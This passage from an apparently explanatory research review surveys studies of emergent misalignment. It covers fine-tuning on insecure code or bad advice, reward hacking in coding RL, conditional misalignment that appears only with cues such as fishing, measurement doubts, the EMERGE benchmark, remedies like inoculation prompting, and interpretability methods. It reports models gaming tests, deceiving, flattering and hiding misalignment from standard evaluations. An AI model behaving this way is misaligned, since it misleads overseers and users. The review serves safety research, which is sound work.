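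Most of these datasets came from language models, at least in part. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used human writing from a chemistry forum. They trained one version of a model on the most upvoted answers and another on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, which suggests that bad content in the training data is not the only possible cause.

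### Reward hacking

In all these experiments, someone chose the data that made the model worse. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training through a loophole, can arise without such a choice. For example, a model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied the effects of reward hacking in training environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) summarise the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. After pretraining, the models were trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and those that discovered reward hacks then also misbehaved on unrelated tests. This is closer to what could go wrong at a developer than training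 on 6,000 deliberately insecure programs is. The training was meant to improve coding, but its side effects included both cheating on the coding tasks and broader misbehaviour.

Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated part of the study outside Anthropic's systems and found some misalignment. Their finding is weaker evidence than the insecure-code result. Commenters on their post agreed that the misalignment rates were low and the error bars fairly wide. They thought this made it hard to conclude much about inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy in which the training prompts declare the bad behaviour acceptable.

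### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A developer who finds emergent misalignment might try to remove it with further training, or to dilute the bad data with good data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that after either remedy, a model can pass the standard test and still misbehave in certain contexts.

One of their datasets consists of recipes, which contain a poisonous ingredient if they include fish and are normal otherwise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20 per cent poisonous recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was also zero for a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent for one bored on a fishing trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA,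 a test of common misconceptions, so it had not become generally worse at answering questions.

The results with insecure code are more dramatic. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. With up to 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. They then added an instruction to answer inside a Python template, which made the output look a little like the training data, though the questions still had nothing to do with code.

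| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o with template | GPT-4.1 with template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Training data with only 5 per cent insecure code caused some misalignment when the test questions used the template. Betley and colleagues had cited an earlier OpenAI study in which misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75 per cent of the data. That threshold now seems to depend as much on the test questions as on the training.

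Retraining had a similar weakness. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard test, but code-related cues still brought out misaligned answers.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the original study's comparison models, which were trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes and had seemed aligned. GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gave misaligned answers when the prompt stated that the task was educational. The request for insecure code had apparently tied the misalignment to a context rather than prevented it. This weakens the original comparison, although apparent intent may still explain why the misalignment doesn't appear everywhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that their reward-hacking model's misalignment depended on context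 after further training on human feedback.

More test questions of the same kind would not solve the problem. If a model answered eight questions 100 times each and no answer was misaligned, an evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that the rate on those questions was below about 0.4 per cent. The evaluator would still not know the rate for prompts about a fishing trip. To find conditional misalignment, an evaluator has to know or guess what was unusual about the training data.

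Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are small and artificial. The remedies often removed misalignment in ordinary contexts and also made it rarer when a cue was present. But real training data is also a mixture, and it is likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones.

### Doubts about the misalignment rate

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single number, the percentage of coherent answers that a judge model scores as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers several times with different judge models and different rules for borderline cases, such as whether an alignment score exactly at the threshold counts as misaligned. The rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and the rules.

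Differences of a few points between studies may therefore mean nothing. The difference between 20 per cent and zero in the original experiment is more reliable, because the same judge scored both models.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. Of its 918 coherent answers to the standard questions, 54 (5.88 per cent) were misaligned. They also tried training on 200 harmless questions and answers about themes such as manure and stool samples, and the rate was 4.52 per cent. For comparison, they cite a rate of 4.01 per cent from another study that trained on deliberately misaligned code.

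So a rate of 5 per cent after training on bad data doesn't show that the badness of the data caused it. Unusual data of any kind might weaken a model's earlier safety training, an example of what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing misaligned models with pretrained models that never had safety training. If fine-tuning simply undid that training, both should do badly on the same questions. Their scores did correlate, but only at about 0.3 on average, and in most comparisons with larger sets of questions the typical scores also differed. Forgetting may explain some of the misalignment, but fine-tuning doesn't simply return the models to their pretrained state.

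Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer at all, and a safety classifier may wrongly label the resulting replies unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks, some of which required an answer of one letter or one word. Some of the models then responded to safety questions in the same way, for example by answering a dangerous request with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

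Studies of emergent misalignment usually discard incoherent answers, which avoids this mistake but can introduce another. Suppose 5 of a model's 100 answers are misaligned before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning turns 25 of the other 95 into gibberish. The misalignment rate rises from 5 per cent to 6.7 per cent (5 out of 75), even though the model gives no more misaligned answers.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this, and the model seemed to stay aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, this resistance largely disappeared and the model could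 become misaligned again.

Although Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than others have claimed, they reproduced the misalignment, and their result on length undermines only the quick cure. If anything, that is bad news for developers who hoped that a few good examples would be enough. The study shows that a researcher can mistake a superficial difference between two datasets for a difference in their moral content, but it used one model and mostly one dataset, so it doesn't show how often answer length has this effect.

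### Separating the side effect from everything else

Some of the critics later worked with colleagues at ETH Zurich to build a better test, the EMERGE benchmark, described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). They count a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, both the prompt and the bad content lie outside the subject of the training, and the change isn't just a loss of ability.

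EMERGE has 3,202 test items from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. Each behaviour has its own scoring guide. Two judge models from different companies score every answer, and the researchers average the changes the two judges find.

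The benchmark was applied to eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on thirteen datasets, giving 104 fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

To separate the side effect from the intended effect, the researchers sorted the test items into fifteen subjects and removed those on the same subject as the training data. For instance, a model trained on insecure code isn't scored on requests to write malware. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, EMERGE doesn't report it for that dataset. The total also excludes behaviours that a dataset targets directly. The boundary between the two effects isn't always clear. Betley and colleagues mention a model that answered a question with code that displays a pop-up invitation to join a cult, which is both insecure code and a misaligned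 answer.

Twelve of the thirteen datasets have a harmless version with the same prompts but good answers. To control for the effects of fine-tuning in general, the researchers trained a second model on each harmless version with identical settings. These models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect. This finding is compatible with the results on unpopular tastes in art, because ordinary good answers depart much less from a model's earlier training than strange ones do, and the controls don't test the effect of strangeness alone.

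EMERGE measures lost competence separately, by testing each model on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions before and after fine-tuning. It flags any model that loses more than five percentage points on average while becoming more misaligned. It also records coherence and refusals separately. Tests that check answers against the facts, such as those for hallucination, leave refusals out of the rate, because otherwise a model could look more truthful by answering fewer questions. Refusals do count in tests of dangerous requests, where refusing is the right answer.

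For each behaviour, the score is the change in the rate divided by the room it had to rise:

Δ = (*r*_after − *r*_before) / (1 − *r*_before).

A rise from 0.50 to 0.70 gives a score of 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, and a rise from 0.05 to 0.25 gives 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21. Both are rises of 20 percentage points, but the first is a larger share of the possible increase. A score of 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time, and a negative score means the model improved.

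This makes common and rare behaviours comparable in one sense, but other choices are also sensible. In the second case the behaviour became five times as frequent, which might matter more than the 0.40 to someone worried about a rare but catastrophic behaviour. The formula also tends to produce large scores for deception, which the original models already showed on 46 to 70 per cent of the test items.

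### Eight models, eight behaviours

The table gives the average results over the thirteen datasets. Capability and coherence are changes in percentage points.

| Model | All behaviours (Δ) | Deception (Δ) | Sycophancy (Δ) | Capability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
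| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral-3-14B became the most misaligned and also lost the most ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and became far less misaligned, while Qwen3-8B became moderately misaligned without losing any, so lost ability can't explain the whole pattern. The fall in coherence is a bigger worry because, in the worst cases, it removed about a quarter of the answers from the calculation, and the remaining answers may not be typical.

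Qwen3.8-27B, at the bottom of the table, hardly changed. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour went from 0.135 to 0.137. The LoRA training had not obviously failed, since the matrices it added converged and were active during the tests. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's design is responsible. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the usual transformer mechanism for combining information from different parts of a text. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the training didn't touch. If this explanation is right, the result may depend on how the researchers fine-tuned the model. The experiment didn't test a method that changes all the model's weights, which might still make it misaligned.

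A low score also doesn't rule out conditional misalignment. EMERGE removes questions close to the subject of the training because they can't show that an effect has spread. But it was questions hinting at the training data that exposed misalignment in the models trained on fish recipes. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release therefore needs nearby questions as well as the distant ones that measure how far an effect has spread.

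### One rate or a profile

The researchers also gave all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original study. The usual misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average EMERGE score across all behaviours, and 0.90 when they used a longer list of 56 questions. So the short test is a reasonable guide to how much damage fine-tuning has done overall, much as one maths benchmark is to general capability.

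The usual rate predicts the *kind* of damage less well, leaving 40.5 per cent of the variance in the behaviour profiles unexplained. It explains 76 to 79 per cent of the variance in hostility to humans, hallucination and abusive content, but only 43 per cent for sycophancy and 28 per cent for deception.

Domingues and colleagues looked at the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. For each pair, they took the behaviour on which the two models differed most. The median of these largest differences was 0.28. The largest of eight differences will always be above zero, even between two measurements of the same model, so they also tested one model on different random samples of the items. This gave a baseline of 0.07, a quarter of the observed figure.

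Many of these pairs probably had a rate of zero, where exact ties are most likely. A score of zero on the eight questions doesn't rule out other harmful behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on these questions, the test that made it famous, but 0.18 for discrimination. A dataset of wrong mathematics also scored 0.00 on the questions, but 0.31 for deception. Most of the models were much smaller than GPT-4o, and earlier work had found that insecure code affects weaker models less.

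The floor of 0.07 may be too low for this comparison. It includes random variation from the choice of test items, but not from training, because the researchers trained each model on each dataset only once. Retraining a model on the same examples in a different order might also change its profile. Until someone repeats the runs, we can't tell how much of the 0.28 comes from the choice of data and model.

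Among the pairs that differed by more than 0.20, deception accounts for 63 per cent of the largest disagreements, but the formula makes differences in deception look larger than they are. When the original deception rate is between 46 and 70 per cent, a difference of 0.28 between two versions of the same model means that their deception rates differ by only about 8 to 15 percentage points. That is still a large difference between two versions that got the same score on the test.

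## Why does narrow training have broad effects, and can they be confined?

Whether a developer can train a model on a narrow task without also making it deceptive or hostile depends partly on why the effects of narrow training spread. Domingues and colleagues call the cause contested and sort the explanations into three groups. Training may strengthen a bad character that the model can already represent, the data may imply an intention or a context, or the training process may favour broad changes over narrow ones.

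### A character the model already represents

People who are reckless about medicine are probably reckless about money too, so a network can better predict text by many authors if it represents what kind of person is writing. Researchers call such a representation a *persona*. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens the persona of a reckless author, the model's answers on other subjects should change as well.

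Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four subjects, including code and sport, Nadaf extracted the four main directions of this difference, which span a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

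Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from the activations on every forward pass. If the columns of a matrix *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, this replaces each activation vector *h* with *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*. In three dimensions, removing the first axis turns (3, 2, 1) into (0, 2, 1). Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to 0.0 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf also added the persona direction to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. Misalignment rose with the strength of the added vector, up to 45.4 per cent, while adding a random vector had no effect.

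A third experiment removed the same subspace from the weight gradient (the changes that the training algorithm is about to make to the weights) instead of from the activations. This had no effect, with 26.6 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the filter. Nadaf interprets this to mean that the model expresses the persona through this subspace, but that the weight changes that strengthen the persona mostly lie in other directions.

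The successful version also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it did not confine the effects of training. The model's adherence to the bad advice in the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf can't tell whether the projection removed a misaligned persona or the ability to play any bad character. The random subspace was also an imperfect control, since it matched the persona subspace in rank but not in how much of the activations it accounted for. All the results come from one model of moderate size.

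### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far each test prompt was from that average. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, but only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

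Li and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning had simply switched the model to an evil character, distance shouldn't matter. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models instructed to be evil. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the instruction. But with the instruction, the correlation varied widely between models. It was −0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B. The results are evidence against a complete change of character, but they don't rule out a persona that becomes stronger mainly in contexts resembling the training data. Such a persona would also be consistent with the model that misbehaved on questions about fishing.

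Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a single shared persona. Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the "misalignment direction" found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the one found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent.

Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar to each other, but not to the direction from insecure code. Nadaf's claim that separately trained models share one structure is based on three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, so it may not apply to models trained on code. The similarity between those three may come partly from the format of their data. When Li and colleagues presented the same training content as advice and as code, the code versions caused less misalignment, with an average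 difference of 52.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted misalignment from activations recorded before fine-tuning, explaining 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores between individual questions. Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 looks stronger, but they averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the layer that worked best. Predicting which questions will bring out misalignment, as both studies do, does not explain why the model learned something that applies beyond its task.

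### Broad solutions may be easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), attributes the broad effects of narrow training to the training process itself. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the paper used measures of efficiency and stability to show that a model learns general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to one task.

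An invented example shows how a broad solution could be more efficient, meaning it needs a smaller change to the weights. Suppose the harmfulness of a model's medical answers is 3*s* + *m*. The weight *s* affects answers on every subject, *m* affects only medical ones, and both start at zero. The model is trained until the harmfulness of its medical answers reaches 10. Raising *m* to 10 and leaving *s* at zero would achieve this. But gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its influence, so *s* grows three times as fast as *m*, and training ends at *s* = 3 and *m* = 1. The total change is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 instead of 10. Answers about law now have a harmfulness of 3*s* = 9, though no training example mentioned law. To get the narrow solution, a developer would have to penalize changes to the model's answers outside medicine.

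Stability is a separate property. A solution is stable if small random changes to the weights reduce its performance on the training task only slightly. Stability would make a solution easier for training to find and keep.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They wanted a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another run but was clearly better aligned. The apparent differences in alignment shrank as the researchers tested more questions, so those differences were probably noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This fits the idea that narrow solutions are hard to find, although changing the learning rate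 is a mild way to search for them.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) are more optimistic in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared late, when the model had nearly finished learning its task, so a developer could keep most of the benefit of training by stopping early. In their experiments with medical data, early stopping would have prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases. This remedy is easy to apply, but it failed in the other third. Betley and colleagues had also found that their model was still improving at its task well after misalignment began.

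Misalignment that tests detect only late in training may have begun early. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely. Even if the probability of such an answer rose a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with 400 answers would have only a 4 per cent chance of catching one.

### What the data imply

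The third explanation is that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters, as Betley and colleagues suspected. Nadaf tested this on the first training step, using identical insecure code that the user either had or hadn't requested for teaching. In 69 per cent of 75 groups of questions, the step raised the probability of misaligned answers more when the code was unrequested. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect the two versions shared, and a training step on ordinary chat raised that probability even more.

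The difference had also disappeared from the model's answers by the end of training. Models trained on the unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Overall, this evidence supports the explanation only weakly, and it comes from a model that showed little misalignment of any kind.

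If a model treats bad data as evidence about whoever wrote it, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. When Nadaf spread 230,000 tokens of bad data over four subjects, 26.9 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent when the same amount covered a single subject. The difference was not statistically significant. A probability-based measure did show an extra effect, but one comparison reversed when it also accounted for changes in the *aligned* answers. Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data over more topics makes misalignment worse. The evidence for this is mixed, but it gives developers no reason to expect that spreading the data would reduce misalignment.

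The three explanations could all be partly right. A persona might be the efficient broad solution that training finds, and the intent implied by the data might affect how much training strengthens that persona.

### The cost of limiting change

A developer can try to confine the effects of training without knowing their cause, by penalising any departure from the original model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives possible answer *i* a probability *q*ᵢ and the new model gives it *p*ᵢ, one common version is

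KL = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model divides its probability 90 to 10 between two answers and the new model divides it 50 to 50, the divergence is 0.51. Training minimises the task loss plus *λ* times the divergence, where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies equally to welcome and unwelcome changes, so a strong penalty also interferes with learning the task.

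*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this penalty with a more targeted one. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a "teacher" model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, researchers filter out any visible clues, and a "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers comes to prefer owls. The same method can transmit misalignment.

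Liu and colleagues explain this with a *preference gap*, the log-probability of a sequence under the teacher's special instruction minus its average log-probability under neutral ones. Suppose a teacher chooses between two sequences with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the owl instruction, and 0.5 each under a neutral one. The gaps are 0.18 and −0.22. The teacher writes the first sequence more often, so the average gap is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22 ≈ 0.02. This average is never negative because it is a KL divergence.

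A student that starts from the same weights has the same gaps, so each batch of numbers tends to push it slightly towards the behaviour that the instruction would cause. The effect of any single example is hard to predict, but the pushes add up over thousands of examples. They seem to depend on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. A Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2 per cent of the time when trained on the most promising sequences from a Qwen teacher, but less than 0.5 per cent of the time when trained on sequences from a Llama or Gemma teacher.

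The targeted penalty is called *corridor regularisation*. Before training, the researchers choose a trait and a fixed set of questions, each with some answers that fit the trait and some that don't. The probabilities of these answers give the model a position along a single "trait direction". During training, they regularly measure the drift *δ* from the starting position and add

*λ*[max(0, *δ* − *w*)² + max(0, −*w* − *δ*)²]

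to the loss, where *w* is half the width of the corridor. With *w* = 0.2, a drift of 0.1 costs nothing and a drift of 0.5 costs 0.09*λ*. The model can change freely in other respects.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher. The rates are averages over three training runs, and accuracy refers to the number task.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
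|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.6% | 99.9% | – |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% | −0.7 |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% | −3.5 |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% | −6.5 |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% | −8.8 |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% | −12.3 |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 99.9% | 0.0 |

The strongest KL penalty gave the lowest rate of misaligned answers but reduced accuracy by 12.3 points. Based on interpolation between the last two KL rows, a penalty that matched the corridor's 6.5 per cent rate of misaligned answers would reduce accuracy by about 11 points, while the corridor caused no measured loss. The corridor's advantage is large, even though its rate varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 5.3 points).

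But writing number sequences is an artificial task, and accuracy at it doesn't show whether other abilities suffered. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the corridor lowered accuracy by about 4 points when the traits were animal preferences. The corridor may also be less targeted than it sounds. In the owl experiment on Qwen, the preference rate was 15.4 per cent after standard training, 2.0 per cent with the corridor, and 2.6 per cent with a control corridor built after shuffling the animal labels. Above all, the developer has to know which trait to watch, whereas a KL penalty also covers side effects that nobody anticipated.

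With longer training, a model may also bypass a penalty on one direction, a problem Liu and colleagues leave open. Nadaf cites two earlier methods that had this problem. One penalised internal features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned in a second pass through the data. The other penalised a trait direction, but the model learned the same trait through other directions.

### Removing concepts during training

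*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks a direction completely instead of penalising movement along it. The method compares activations before and after a harmful fine-tuning run to find the directions that changed, then repeats the run with those directions removed from the activations. According to Nadaf, it reduced misalignment about tenfold.

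Nadaf's projection experiment used almost the same operation as concept ablation, but took its directions from the model before any harmful training. Concept ablation takes them from a fully trained, misaligned model, so the developer has to do an extra training run and notice the side effect before removing it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts but not the training algorithm. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leaves it out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. This fits the explanation based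 on context, since the instruction already accounts for the Spanish.

A good inoculation prompt should bring out the behaviour even before training. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly different instructions brought out a behaviour before training and how well they later worked as inoculations. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings, including reward hacking and sycophancy. Such prompts can be hard to find for models with safety training. The instructions tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to bring out emergent misalignment, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

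Inoculation prompting may also suppress a bad habit without teaching a good one. A model that no longer endorses a user's false claim should still correct it, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely did so on a set of arithmetic problems. The added instruction also makes the training prompts less like the test prompts, so a model may show less of *everything* it learned when the instruction is missing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examined seven setups and warns that researchers can misread comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning if they don't control for this difference.

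Prompts can also still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code while instructing them to be a malicious, evil assistant. The models seemed aligned when given no special instruction, but "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Instructions to write insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it back to some degree.

Using an invented word as the cue does not solve this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model whose misalignment score on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.17 to 0.37 when the word appeared in the prompt. Ordinary words such as "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised the score, to 0.27 and 0.33. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent the misalignment, so the model had apparently learned to respond to the word more than to its meaning.

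Prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour can look different from the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity between the model's activations on a test prompt and on the inoculated training prompts predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it resembles Li and colleagues' finding about distance from the training data. An evaluator with access to the training prompts and the activations could use such a measure to choose which test prompts to try first.

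## Can an output be traced to one mechanism inside the model?

Persona directions and distance from the training data help predict a model's behaviour across many prompts. An investigator may also want to explain a single output, such as harmful advice, by finding the part of the forward pass that caused it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to do this by working out what computations a network performs.

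Interpretability researchers usually explain a model's behaviour with *circuits*, which are sets of components and the connections between them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a list of features is not enough to explain behaviour because it describes activations in isolation, while many behaviours arise from components that interact across layers. An output may therefore have several causes, and it isn't clear that anyone can say how much each contributed.

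### Swapping one activation

In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two similar prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. For example, a model should complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers run the model on this prompt, which is called the *clean run*, and save its activations. For the *corrupted run*, they change Dallas to Oakland, so the right answer becomes "Sacramento". They then repeat the corrupted run but replace one activation, at one layer and one word, with its value from the clean run, and the later layers compute as usual from there. If the answer moves back towards "Austin", the activation carried information about the city or its state.

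To measure the effect, they can subtract the model's score for Sacramento from its score for Austin. (These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities.) Suppose the difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 after the swap. The activation has then recovered

(3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 75 per cent

of the difference between the runs. Repeating this for every layer and word gives a map of where the information is at each stage.

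The map that patching produces depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, because patching misses whatever the two runs have in common. Both prompts ask for a capital, so the activations that represent "capital" are almost the same in both runs, and swapping them has almost no effect. Those activations still matter to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the features for naming a capital in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Correlations between models have a similar limitation, since they miss whatever all the models share.

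Lindsey and colleagues also swapped a whole group of features. They suppressed the features for Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated the features for California that they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", so it seems to work out the state before the capital. But they also found signs of a shortcut alongside this two-step reasoning.

### Tracing the steps

Patching can show that an activation matters without showing how its effect reaches the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to map the model's intermediate steps on a single prompt.

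In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token. The researchers train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLP layers. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, but training penalises it for using many at once, so only about 235 are active for an average token. These units are the features in the graph, and many of them respond to something a person can name.

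In a small 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, at their values in the original run. The adjusted network then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

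With these parts fixed, the effects of features on one another are linear. If feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ and its connection to feature *t* has weight *w*ₛₜ, its effect on *t* is

*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ,

and the total input to *t* is the sum of all such effects. Three features with activations of 4, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5 have effects of 2, 0.5 and −0.5, so *t* receives 2 in total. The division of credit is simple here because the effects add up.

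Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the connections into each node, ignoring signs, so that they sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its connections, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths. If X supplies 0.6 of the input to Y, Y supplies 0.5 of the input to the output, and X supplies another 0.2 directly, X's influence is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. With all the connections in a matrix *A*, the influences are

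*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by 20 per cent. People then group related features by hand.

The finished graph describes the imitation, so it only suggests how the original model works. To check it, the researchers change features in the original model, often by reversing their sign, and see whether later features and the output respond as predicted. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured when the first feature was ablated. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

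### Adding 36 and 59

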